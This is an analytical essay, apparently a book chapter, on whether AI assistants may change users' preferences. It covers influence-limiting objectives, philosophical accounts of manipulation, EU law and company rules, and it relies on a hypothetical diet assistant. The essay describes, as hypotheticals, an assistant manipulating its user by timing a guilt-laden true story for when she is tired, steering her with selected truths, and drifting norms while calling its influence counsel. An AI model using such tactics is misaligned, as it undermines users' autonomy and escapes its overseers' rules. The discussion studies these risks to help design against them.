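Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns it 1 point and the short path 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the 10 points. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the system plans as if pushing would not clear the way, so it takes the long path. They also tested a version that acts at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes pushes the person in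 by accident. When that happens, it takes the short path. Such a system responds to changes in the delicate part of the world without trying to cause them. Likewise, if Alice's sister talked her out of worrying, the assistant could adapt to a more relaxed Alice.

They suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate part would have developed. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy, but this requires a good simulation. A designer who lacks one can use a rule of thumb about how preferences usually drift, or assume they stay as they are.

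Farquhar and colleagues tested all three on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users become more interested in the topics they see, and good recommendations bring them back more often. The researchers treated the users' interests as delicate but let the system build loyalty by serving people well. All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary training, without noticeably reducing accuracy.

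The interests still drifted. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, because in this simulation seeing a topic always makes people like it more. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people their favourite topics, so it strengthens those tastes even though it has no incentive to.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being dropped or used as a mallet. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are exposed to many competing influences. In their example of an unstable state, the articles a person finds most interesting happen to be the ones that would radicalise her. Nobody has a general way to prove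 that a state is stable.

An assistant that talks to someone every day is a harder case than a news feed. Alice hears from one assistant many times a day, rather than from many sources that counteract one another, so the effects of even its accidental habits of phrasing could add up. Carroll and colleagues count such side effects as influence incentives whenever every best policy produces them. Farquhar and colleagues use a narrower definition, which counts only cases where changing the person is a means to a higher score. Their definition captures what people usually resent about manipulation, but the broader one is more useful for judging whether a year with the assistant will change who Alice is.

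### Limiting how far a person can move

Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so they try to limit how much they do so. They worry about large or rapid shifts caused mainly by the system, such as when a feed of short, exciting videos leaves someone unable to enjoy a long book.

They compare a person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with her expected preferences under a baseline policy π<sub>0</sub>. The gap at time *t* is

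Δ(*t*) = *d*(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>], E<sub>π0</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>])

where *d* is some measure of distance. The constraint has two parts. The gaps must add up to no more than a total budget *B*, and no single gap may exceed a limit δ<sub>max</sub>.

Suppose the company measures how much Alice cares about her health on a scale from 0 to 1. She would stay at 0.6 without the assistant, but with it she drops to 0.5 on the first day and stays there. The gap is 0.1 each day, which is within a daily limit of 0.15. But the gaps add up, so the assistant uses up a total budget of 1 in ten days, even if it has no further effect on her after the first.

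The example shows two oddities in the formula. First, a lasting change counts again every day, so it uses far more of the budget than a brief one of the same size. That may be sensible, since lasting changes matter more, but the right budget then depends on how long the company keeps counting. Second, the daily limit restricts how far Alice may be from the baseline at any moment, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. It would allow an overnight jump of 0.15 but not a shift of 0.2 spread over a year.

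Averages can also hide influence. If the assistant were equally likely to push Alice up to 0.8 or down to 0.4, her expected position would still be 0.6, and the formula would register no influence. Comparing the full range of outcomes would fix this.

The cap is one of five constraints that Kanwal and Tran propose. Another is that a system should not, on average, increase the factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would stop the assistant from calming Alice with the false claim that salt is harmless, but not from calming her with carefully chosen truths, such as how many people with her blood pressure live to ninety.

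### Good influence

The most serious objection to the view is that people value teachers, friends and books largely because they change what people want. Someone who learns how factory farms raise chickens may stop wanting to eat chicken, and a good piano teacher leaves a pupil wanting to play better music.

The AI researcher Max Harms ran into this problem in 2024 while trying to write a formula for an AI system that lets people correct it. Steven Byrnes discusses the attempt in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Harms wanted to penalise manipulation but could not define it, so as a stopgap he penalised every change in a person's values from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He disliked this solution because it discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would approve of on reflection, even by "talking about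 the history of philosophy".

Byrnes thought that Harms had understated the problem, since facts can also change what a person wants, though he later added that this might be too strong. How much facts change wants depends partly on what counts as a want. If Alice learns that the kitchen has run out of burgers and orders noodles, she has only found another way to get dinner. But if she learns what years of salt have done to her arteries and stops enjoying burgers, it is much harder to say that her wants haven't changed. A designer could try to protect only her deeper values and let new information change the rest, but would then need to know which of her wants count as deeper values.

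A more promising version lets the assistant inform Alice but gives it no incentive to change what she wants. She might change her mind after hearing the facts, but the assistant would not have picked them to produce that change. Byrnes finds this attractive and close to how people ordinarily think about manipulation. He rejects it for the use of AI he cares about most, which is explaining important and unfamiliar truths. He argues that a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands, notice where she is confused, and try another approach when one fails. That means trying to change her beliefs, which are hard to separate from her desires.

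His argument works well against complete indifference, but less well against an assistant that cares whether Alice understands her blood results without caring whether she then orders the salad. Doctors often try to behave this way, and some manage it. Training an assistant to do so is difficult. If the company measures understanding by asking Alice whether she now sees why salad is better, it restores the assistant's incentive to change what she wants.

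Limiting the total amount of change does not help to separate counsel from manipulation, as Byrnes also points out, because both can change a person's goals a great deal. The appendix applies the numbers from Bob's table to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged when she is tired, but once energised she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. An objective that depends only on the numbers has to treat Diana and Bob alike, so a rule that protects him from conspiracy theories also prevents the trainer from nudging her. Some people will think the trainer should leave her alone if that is what she wants while tired.

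Kanwal and Tran accept part of this criticism. They say a no-intervention baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation, but not when a person's existing preferences involve harm, as in addiction. A smoker who asks for help to stop wanting cigarettes is asking for a large change, and a small influence budget would preserve the craving.

### What doing nothing means

Most of these proposals depend on what Alice would have wanted if the assistant had done nothing. With a recommender, one can at least imagine inaction as an unsorted list, though even that choice is partly arbitrary. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to decide that showing ordinary news counted as inaction.

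It is harder to say what inaction would be for an assistant in daily use. If Alice asks whether her blood pressure is dangerous and the assistant stays silent, she may take the silence as bad news. If she asks it to order dinner and it does nothing, it has refused. Over a longer period, such as a year, the baseline is Alice as she would be if she had lived without the assistant. She might have joined a cooking class, relied more on her sister or used a rival company's assistant. Nobody can observe what she would have wanted in that case, so the company would have to estimate it with the same kind of user model whose influence it is trying to limit.

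The baseline also includes everyone else's influence. If a burger chain's ads would have won Alice over, an assistant that blocks them at her request moves her away from the baseline and counts as influencing her. A strict rule against influence would discourage it from protecting her. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting, so a designer might compare an AI tutor with a human tutor instead of with no tutor. This is sensible, but whoever chooses the comparison also decides how much influence is normal.

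Penalties for departing from a baseline can also produce strange behaviour. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes tests in which a system takes a vase off a conveyor belt. Under some penalties based on the inaction baseline, the system then undoes this, because the vase would have broken if the system had never acted. An assistant with a similar penalty might help Alice enjoy vegetables, as she asked, and then talk her out of it to restore the tastes she would have had without its help.

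In the vase test, offsetting didn't occur when the baseline was the starting point, or what would happen if the assistant paused for just one step. Both baselines have drawbacks when applied to a person. Comparing the user with a fixed starting point makes any growth look like damage, even growth the assistant didn't cause. If the baseline resets at every step, it includes whatever the assistant has already done to her, so the comparison could miss a slow change that no single conversation reveals.

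Carroll and colleagues recognise that inaction is hard to define in practice, but they still find the idea useful for analysis. They say designers should be more cautious about influence where a baseline is especially hard to find. By that standard, a personal assistant calls for more caution than almost any other product.

### What the view means for Alice

The view deals best with the version of Alice's story in which the assistant soothes away her worries because contented users give high ratings. A path-specific objective would remove the assistant's reason to soothe her. It would also help the obedience view, which did not address an assistant that steers what its user tells it to do. If the assistant got no extra reward for completing orders it had led the user to want, it would have less reason to mention the calories and leave out the check-up.

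This view does not settle whether the assistant should order tonight's burger. If the company holds Alice's preferences fixed as they are this evening, the assistant should order it. If the company holds them fixed as they were when she first asked for help, the assistant should refuse, and should keep refusing next year even if she has thought it over and changed her mind. The company would need one of the other views to choose between these two sets of preferences.

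If the company treats Alice's craving tonight as delicate, the assistant gets no credit when a reminder about her check-up makes the craving fade. Since reminders are also slightly annoying, the assistant would probably learn not to give them, even though Alice may well want them. The company could instead treat only her lasting concern for her health as delicate and leave her cravings open to influence. The assistant would then have a reason to remind her, but also a reason to influence her cravings by any means that works, including making her feel guilty about her father's heart attack.

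Alice also asked for help to live more healthily, and for many people that includes coming to want different food. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent a person's preferences about how their own preferences should change. To take her request seriously, an assistant would need permission to influence her, perhaps with recipes and encouragement but not with fear. Within that permission, her request would give it an incentive to change what she wants, and its designers would have to judge the methods it uses.

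## The view that an assistant may change minds, but not by manipulation

Alice asked for help living more healthily, but an assistant that may never influence her can do little for her. Some people would therefore let it change what she wants by persuasion but not by manipulation, so they have to define manipulation.

### Why the means matter

Diana's trainer nudges her off the sofa, while Bob's feed turns him into a conspiracy theorist. An objective based only on scores could not distinguish the two cases. Someone who judges influence by the methods used can also consider what the trainer and the feed did. If the trainer says "You always feel better afterwards", Diana can check that against her own experience.

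Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form. Someone might be glad to love opera because she took a course on it, but appalled to love it because of subliminal messages. One reason they give is that a person who did not notice the process cannot correctly understand why she has the preference. In their view, it is acceptable for people to change through learning and deliberate work on their own character, but not through manipulation or induced addiction.

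People also learn who they are partly from others. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) imagines a mother whose proud son wants to be an oncologist. She asks how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. Her question may end his ambition, but it does so by giving him something to think about. Brown adds that recommendations help most when people understand why they are getting them. Therapists often go further than the mother, since their clients come to them to change. But a client normally knows what the therapist is trying to do and can stop going.

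*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a car dealer who wants her sales team to work late in summer. She persuades them if she argues that shoppers stay out later on long days, so the team would earn more commission. She could also openly offer overtime pay, which they can turn down. If she threatens to sack them, she coerces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) warns that defining manipulation as every other kind of influence would condemn nearly everything people do to affect one another apart from arguing.

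### A true story at half past ten

Suppose Alice's father had a heart attack at 58. A month earlier his doctor had told him to change his diet, and he had said he would start on Monday. The assistant knows this from Alice's messages to her sister.

At half past ten on a Friday, tired after a long day, Alice starts to order a burger. The assistant predicts that she will cancel and keep to her diet if it tells her the story now. It could have raised the subject at lunch, when she would have thought it over calmly, but it predicted that the story would have less effect then. Her blood results would have less effect at any hour. It tells her the story without explaining why it chose that story or why it waited.

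Every sentence is true, and Alice once stated the aim herself. The story is also relevant, because heart disease runs in families. But she has known the story for years, so she learns nothing new from hearing it.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it, or if it undermines the usually reliable assumptions that would let her become aware of it. To count as manipulation, the influence must also be intentional and succeed. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as guilt or the habit of overrating vivid examples. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), makes targeting and exploiting such weaknesses part of its definition of online manipulation.

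Susser and colleagues give an example very close to Alice's case. A man who loves martinis plans an evening of drinking, though he agrees that he shouldn't. His friends post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing he will probably see them, and he decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues say the friends manipulated him, even though the facts were true and the decision was better by his own standards. They say friends who openly parade martinis in front of him would not be manipulating him, because he can see what they are doing and resist it.

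The best counterexample is an open guilt trip. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels. He hides nothing, yet most people would say he manipulated her. Susser and colleagues reply that if someone in Janice's position could not resist, she was coerced, and if she could, she simply acted on bad reasons. This reply is hard to accept, because her father did not force her, and it would be odd to say that he persuaded her in the way the car dealer persuaded her staff.

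Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds that on this account an attempt stops counting as manipulation once the target sees through it. Potential victims could then end manipulation by being more alert, which puts the burden on the wrong people. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by focusing on manipulative *practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

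Alice can see the story but not why the assistant chose it. She will probably assume that her father came up only because of the burger. On this account, the assistant therefore manipulated her. It would not have done so if it had said, "I'm mentioning this now because I think it will change your mind."

### Bypassing reason

Another idea is that manipulators go around a person's judgement instead of appealing to it. The difficulty is in saying what "around" means.

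Read strictly, the definition covers only influences that work without any deliberation, like subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. But someone who gives in to nagging or a guilt trip has usually thought about it, so the strict reading leaves out some of the most familiar kinds of manipulation. A looser reading counts any influence that isn't rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's counterexamples include dressing up for an interview, which few people would call manipulative, even though the employer learns almost nothing from it about what the candidate is like on an ordinary day.

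The philosopher Massimo Renzo takes a middle position. He thinks manipulators exploit a person's ability to reason so that she responds less well to the reasons she has. This account fits many cases, but how it applies depends on which reasons count. Alice has a reason to protect her heart and another to enjoy her Friday ritual. The story may help her respond to the first while making her neglect the second.

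On the strict reading, the assistant did not manipulate Alice, because she thinks about her father and then decides. On the loose reading it did, because her tiredness and feelings strongly influence her decision. On Renzo's account, the answer would depend on whether she weighs the story less well at half past ten at night than she would at noon. The assistant waited because it expected her to react differently at night, but a stronger reaction is not always a worse one.

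### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in all these ways, giving him false beliefs and unjustified jealousy.

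Noggle's account has difficulty explaining why pressure can be manipulative. Suppose a teenager nags his mother for a new phone until she buys it. She correctly believes that he would have kept nagging, and her irritation is appropriate, so it is hard to find anything faulty in her state of mind. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to say that manipulators induce mistakes, and that pressure induces the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement. This explains the case of a mother who buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. It works less well for a mother who sensibly decides that buying the phone is worth it to stop the nagging, because she is not acting against her better judgement.

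Whether the assistant manipulated Alice depends on whether her fear is proportionate to her risk. If the story makes her feel that tonight's burger could kill her, her fear is excessive and the assistant manipulated her. But if she has been underrating her risk for months, the story may bring her fear closer to what the facts support. The late hour matters only if it distorts what she feels or attends to. If ordering the burger would go against her better judgement, the assistant has arguably prevented a mistake.

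Another question is who sets the standard for what counts as a faulty state. Noggle's original account used the influencer's own view, so a manipulator tries to produce a state that he himself considers faulty. But an assistant trained only to keep people on their diets may have no view about how frightened Alice should be. An objective standard avoids this problem, but then someone has to decide how much fear of eating a burger is appropriate.

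### Indifference to reasons

Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A person acts manipulatively if he tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method shows her any reasons she may have for it. This can be manipulative even if he is completely open about what he is doing and right that it is good for her.

Klenk's example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would have chosen them even if they did nothing to show users why meditation is worthwhile, perhaps because they increase use of the app. They are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users why meditation is worthwhile.

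The main objection is that the definition covers too much. It includes a father who gets his small daughter to brush her teeth by turning it into a race, and a great deal of ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. His reply is consistent, but anyone who wants assistants to avoid manipulation altogether would then need a second test to pick out the wrongful cases.

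On this account, the assistant did manipulate Alice, because it chose the story for its effect and would have shown her a photograph of a salad if that had worked better. Had it chosen the story to help her see her own risk, the same words at the same hour would not have been manipulative. In 2021, Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most of them could not grasp cause and effect. Today's assistants can explain reasons fluently, so what their training rewards matters more. If a company rewards its assistant when users keep to their diets, the assistant has little incentive to help Alice understand her risk.

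### The verdicts

| Account | Did the assistant manipulate Alice? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | She does not know why she is hearing the story tonight |
| Bypassing reason, read strictly | No | She thinks about the story before she decides |
| Bypassing reason, read loosely | Yes | Tiredness and emotion do much of the work |
| Faulty states of mind (Noggle) | Only if her fear or attention goes further than the facts support | How well her response fits her real risk |
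| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes | The assistant chose the story for its effect, not for what it would show her |

On all of these accounts, the assistant can be manipulating her even if the story is true, mainly because it hid its choice of story and because of when it told the story and why it chose it. If it told her the same story at lunch, explained why, and wanted her to understand her risk, it would be manipulating her only on the loosest definition.

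Some philosophers have stopped looking for a single definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a matter of degree, depending on how many typical features a case has, such as exploiting a weakness or lacking openness. Barnhill suggests that in practice it is often enough to identify the feature people object to and ask whether it is a problem. This suits designers, who can forbid an assistant to wait until a user is tired before trying to persuade them, without first defining manipulation.

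These accounts mostly describe human manipulators, and an assistant may have no intention in the ordinary sense. It may instead have tried many messages on many users during training and kept the ones that worked. If manipulation requires intent, as Susser and colleagues believe, perhaps nobody manipulated Alice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several answers to this problem, including the idea that a system is manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent such influence. That idea seems the most useful, because a company can test whether its assistant saves emotional stories for late at night.

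Alice's earlier aim may make the manipulation less wrong, but it does not show that the assistant didn't manipulate her. The encyclopedia describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He seems justified on balance, and he is supporting a choice she made freely, but it would still have been better to find another way. The assistant has a weaker excuse than Tonya's friend, because one burger would do Alice much less harm than an abusive partner could do Tonya, and the assistant had not tried a plain reminder first.

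### Steering with true statements

A rule against lying restrains most people fairly well, because they know only a few relevant truths and can only guess how someone will react to each. A detailed user model removes both limits. Suppose the assistant could tell Alice any of 30 true and relevant things about burgers at any of ten moments in the day, giving it 300 options. If she would cancel 95% of the time after the most effective option and 5% of the time after the least effective, the assistant can largely determine what she has for dinner without lying, and lying would give it little more influence.

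The numbers are invented, and how far real assistants move people is a separate empirical question. But the example shows why nobody could detect the steering by checking the assistant's statements one at a time, since each would pass. The steering would show only in the pattern of what the assistant says, when it says it, and what it leaves out. An assistant meant to help Alice understand her risk would sometimes mention facts that weigh against cancelling, such as how little difference one burger makes, while an assistant meant only to get her to cancel would never mention them.

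A defender might point out that the assistant cannot avoid influencing Alice, because it has to say something at some time, but that does not justify choosing a remark for an effect that depends on her being tired. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of Jones, who cannot help bumping into people on a crowded underground train. This doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

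The same user model could make the assistant more careful. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers of emotionally expressive AI should look for vulnerable *situations* and not rely only on lists of vulnerable groups. How easily a person is misled can change from one conversation to the next. Alice belongs to no obvious group that needs protection, but late on a Friday she is tired, alone with a craving, and talking to a system that remembers her family history. An assistant that recognises this could choose that moment to tell her the emotional story, or could save it for another time.

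Legislators and companies have had to draw a line between persuasion and manipulation, although some people think none exists when an assistant can predict its user this well.

### What European law forbids

*Article 5(1)(a)* of the EU AI Act bans some forms of manipulation outright. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour even if no one intended it.

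The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission reads the ban. It issued them in draft in February 2025 and adopted them that July. The guidelines do not bind the courts. They set out four conditions, all of which a practice must meet for the ban to apply.

| Condition | The story about Alice's father |
|---|---|
| Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Met, if the company offers the assistant in the EU |
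| The system deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable. Alice reads every word, so the story is not subliminal, but the choice and timing may be purposefully manipulative |
| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken | Partly met. She would otherwise have ordered the burger, but it is doubtful that a true and relevant story impairs her ability to make an informed decision |
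| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group | Almost certainly not met, because she misses a burger |

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the guidelines' example of a subliminal message is an image or text that flashes by too quickly in a video for the viewer to notice. Nothing like that happened to Alice. The second condition is easier to meet than the word "purposefully" suggests. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the draft guidelines did not require any human intent to deceive, so a system that picked up the late-night method during training could still meet the condition.

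The last condition keeps Alice's assistant within the law. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the EU AI Act, describes significant harm as including sufficiently important damage to physical or psychological health or to financial interests. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, calls the notion ambiguous. An assistant might count as causing significant harm if it told Alice such stories every night until she was afraid to eat, or if it used the same method to sell her a ruinous loan.

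The ban is therefore much narrower than any of the philosophers' accounts. Hardly any of them think manipulation is wrong only when it harms someone, which is why people still argue about nudges that benefit their targets. Legislators had reason to be more cautious, because a ban on all careless influence in Klenk's sense would cover much of advertising.

### What the companies forbid

Anthropic's rules are stricter than the law, and manipulation can break them without causing harm. Mowshowitz's commentary *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists "non-manipulative" separately from "non-deceptive" among the qualities that the constitution includes under honesty. The distinction matters for Alice because the assistant did not deceive her about any fact. Askell and colleagues say that Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and should appeal to emotion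 only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. They also treat it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

The story is accurate and relevant, so it passes that test, but the timing probably breaks the rule about weaknesses. The disclosure test gives the clearest result, because few people would be happy to hear "I waited until you were tired because the story works better then." This test resembles the hidden-influence account and has the same gap, since Janice's father would have been comfortable telling her what he was doing. He may have broken the rule about emotional appeals instead, if he exaggerated when he said he was sick with fear.

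OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". This mainly concerns how people use the models, and it does not define manipulation. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, an earlier version had a more specific rule that barred models from steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives. Maginative's examples are climate policy and taxation, where a balanced answer can set out both sides. The rule is harder to apply to a single remark about dinner, since every short reply leaves almost everything out. Still, an assistant that mentions the father's heart attack and never the small effect of one burger is emphasising selectively by any ordinary standard. The 2026 version's advice to help users reflect also counts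 against the assistant, because it chose the hour when Alice was least likely to do so.

Under both companies' rules, the assistant could raise the subject at lunch, give Alice her blood results along with the story, and tell her that it hopes she will skip the burger. If she orders one that night anyway, someone who objects only to manipulation has no position on whether the assistant should refuse, because an open refusal is not manipulation. They would have to rely on the arguments for obedience or paternalism to decide.

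The assistant could also ask Alice, on a quiet afternoon, what she would like to hear the next time she orders late. If she says "Remind me about Dad", the story at half past ten is no longer a hidden influence, because she chose it and knows why she is hearing it. It is closer to the warning buzzer that McGeer's trainee pilot relies on.

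## Whether persuasion and manipulation differ once responses can be predicted

Philosophers disagree about whether the story of Alice's father's heart attack manipulates her, but most of them assume that manipulation and honest persuasion really differ. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who focuses on how the brain works, doubts that the difference would mean much for a machine that understood people well enough. He made this argument in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, published on 11 May 2026.

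He is writing about a hypothetical future AI that learns and plans much as a human brain does, and he declines to comment on language models, the technology behind today's assistants. His main argument still applies to Alice's assistant, because that argument depends on how well a system can predict people. Some of his reasons for rejecting solutions apply less well, because they concern which goals he knows how to give a brain-like system.

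### An idea built on an uncaused will

Someone watching a friend drink coffee can't predict each movement of her hand, but can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth. The watcher says that she wants coffee, and usually explains no further. According to Byrnes, people picture an uncaused self that does the wanting. They therefore feel that any cause of a choice takes away some of the person's freedom, and more if it predicts the choice well. Someone who learns that a hormone from her empty stomach is making her hungry may feel a little like a puppet.

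People think about manipulation in the same way. If a man lies to a colleague about what a button does and she presses it, they trace her action back to him, because it served what he wanted. If he tells her the truth and she decides to press it, they trace the action only as far as her.

Alice's decision also had causes, which people rarely look for but a good predictor would often find. Her sister might think she simply wanted a burger, while the assistant could point to a missed lunch, a bad meeting and an advert at six o'clock. Traced back far enough, all of Alice's choices begin outside her, whether the assistant advised her honestly or played on her guilt, so tracing the causes no longer distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. Byrnes compares influencing someone this predictable to balancing a pile of rocks, where nobody wonders whether they are letting the rocks be themselves.

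A mistaken impression can be harmless when people don't rely on it. The moon seems to follow people as they walk at night, yet someone who sees it that way can still plot a course to it for NASA. Byrnes points out that she succeeds because she relies on physics at work and ignores how the moon seems to move. An AI that planned with an accurate model of people would likewise stop using the everyday picture of them, including the idea of manipulation.

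He also thinks that people use "counsel" and "manipulation" partly to show whether they like an influence. People who are good at changing what others want seldom call themselves manipulators. They talk about inspiration or leadership, and they buy books like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI that aimed for some outcome, and also aimed not to manipulate anyone, could steer people towards the outcome while classing everything it did as helpful counsel. If Alice's assistant had come to favour salads, it could class the story at half past ten as a timely reminder.

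The last step of the argument is the most worrying, and it doesn't depend on free will. Even when the rule against bribery is clear, officials still call bribes gifts. A better definition of manipulation might therefore fix the concept without stopping a system from misapplying it.

### The repairs Byrnes rejects

Harms's stopgap penalises every departure from what a person would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes considers replacing that baseline with what the person would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. The AI would then be counselling the person if it moved them towards those conclusions and manipulating them if it moved them away.

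He worries that a person with unlimited time to think might go mad, that some people might reflect their way to false beliefs, and that an AI serving the imagined person might not accept correction from the real one. He sets the idea aside mainly because he does not know what training would give a brain-like AI such an abstract goal. That problem matters less for language models, which can at least follow the description. The definition also ignores methods, which would be a fault in any system. A lie that made Alice skip a burger would count as counsel if she would have skipped it on reflection.

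Byrnes rejects limits on an AI's overall impact because good advice can change people as much as manipulation can. He also rejects making the AI indifferent to what the user ends up wanting, because a good explainer has to care what the listener believes. A commenter on his post suggests a compromise in which the AI aims only for the user to fully understand the evidence. If she understood it and still dismissed the conclusion out of prejudice, the AI would leave her alone. This rule is hard to follow when the AI is sure of its conclusion, because it may take her disagreement as proof that she hasn't understood. Another commenter points out that a conspiracy theorist feels he is patiently clearing up other people's confusion, just as someone who is right does.

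Byrnes also considers defining an agent as someone whose goal an observer can predict she will reach, but not how, as with a chess master who will surely win by moves that a novice can't foresee. He objects that if an AI brainwashed him into wanting paperclips and he then devised a clever plan to make them, he would still count as an agent under this definition. The definition would also exclude anyone whose every move the observer could predict.

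The remaining solution is for the AI to learn which kinds of influence people in general, and its user in particular, consider good, and to avoid the rest. Byrnes expects anyone who works on language models to find this the obvious answer. He adds that people should judge an influence before it affects them, because a brainwashed person is happy about it afterwards.

Byrnes objects that an AI can shift the judgement too. He imagines one that wants to maximize people's pleasure while respecting their norms. It might gradually change the norms until people accepted a life of drugged bliss, without taking any step they would have called manipulation at the time. If users' tolerance for pressure grew by 2% a month, it would double in about three years, and nobody would notice the change from one month to the next. Byrnes is unsure how serious this problem is.

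Two of his readers argue about it using the example of an AI that likes pink ponies. One would instruct the AI not to do anything he would consider manipulative, and to report anything borderline. If it admitted that it kept describing futures in ways that made ponies look appealing, he could tell it to stop. The other expects the AI to find methods that his standards happen to allow, or to arrange things so that he never asks. The first reader replies that an AI that truly wanted to follow the instruction would use all its intelligence to spot manipulation rather than to get around the rule. They mostly agree about what manipulation is, but disagree about whether training can produce an AI that cares more about the instruction than about ponies.

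People who test today's models rely on a definition of this everyday kind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. Rational persuasion uses evidence that has to survive the person's own scrutiny. The definition concerns how an influence works, so it does not require people's choices to be uncaused, although the word "autonomy" raises some of that difficulty again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

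In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes tentatively favours building a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that takes pride in working out what is true and telling people. His proposal describes the AI's character but doesn't define manipulation, and he still lists the gradual drift of values among the dilemmas he has not solved.

### Minds that must not manipulate themselves

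John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks manipulation may have a natural definition, though he cannot state it. In the comments on Byrnes's post, he argues that a general intelligence might solve hard problems by splitting them into smaller ones and handing those to parts of itself that work in the same general way. A part could often do its own job better by taking over the others and making them help. If the parts did this freely, the whole system could never finish anything complicated, so any mind that finishes complicated tasks must have some method of stopping its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive at much the same method, and that people may already use it without being able to describe it.

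He and David Lorell had explained the idea with cooks in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025). Someone who cares only about baking one cake doesn't mind if the oven melts afterwards. But when she goes out for cocoa powder, she must not smash the eggs, because she needs them for the cake. In a restaurant kitchen, she also has to leave the eggs where the other chefs will find them. A task that serves a larger purpose comes with unstated limits, such as not interfering with other tasks and keeping the work visible to others. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, an earlier version of the idea, gives the example of someone who plans to decorate a flat with paintings and puts off deciding how to attach them to the wall.

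Byrnes replies that human minds do not have separate parts with goals of their own. Someone drying a wet sweater before an evening out won't shrink it in a hot dryer, because she still has in mind that she wants to look nice. A reader answers that people do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Another thinks the argument holds even without separate parts. A person who needs to buy food may set a reminder, but she never thinks of making herself sick so that she'll be hungrier and buy more. She can predict how both would affect her later self, but she seriously considers only the reminder.

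A further comment comes closest to a usable definition of manipulation. A reasoner that found that certain strange messages could overwrite its goals would protect itself against them, but not against evidence and argument, because it needs those to get things right. Manipulation would then be influence that a reasoner would block if it understood how the influence worked. Alice can say whether she would block the effect of tiredness if she were able to.

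Wentworth admits that his argument is "frustratingly non-constructive", since it suggests that a definition exists without supplying one. It also assumes that all the parts serve one purpose. A reader of the cooking example objects that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, whereas an assistant that earns commission on salads does not share Alice's purpose. Wentworth and Lorell hope that the same limits would help with almost any goal, so that an AI could respect them without sharing anyone's goals. These limits might protect Alice's money and time, which are useful for most things she could want. It is less clear that they would protect her particular wants, since a head chef can reassign a cook from soup to fish without harming the restaurant.

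### Predictable choices that are still one's own

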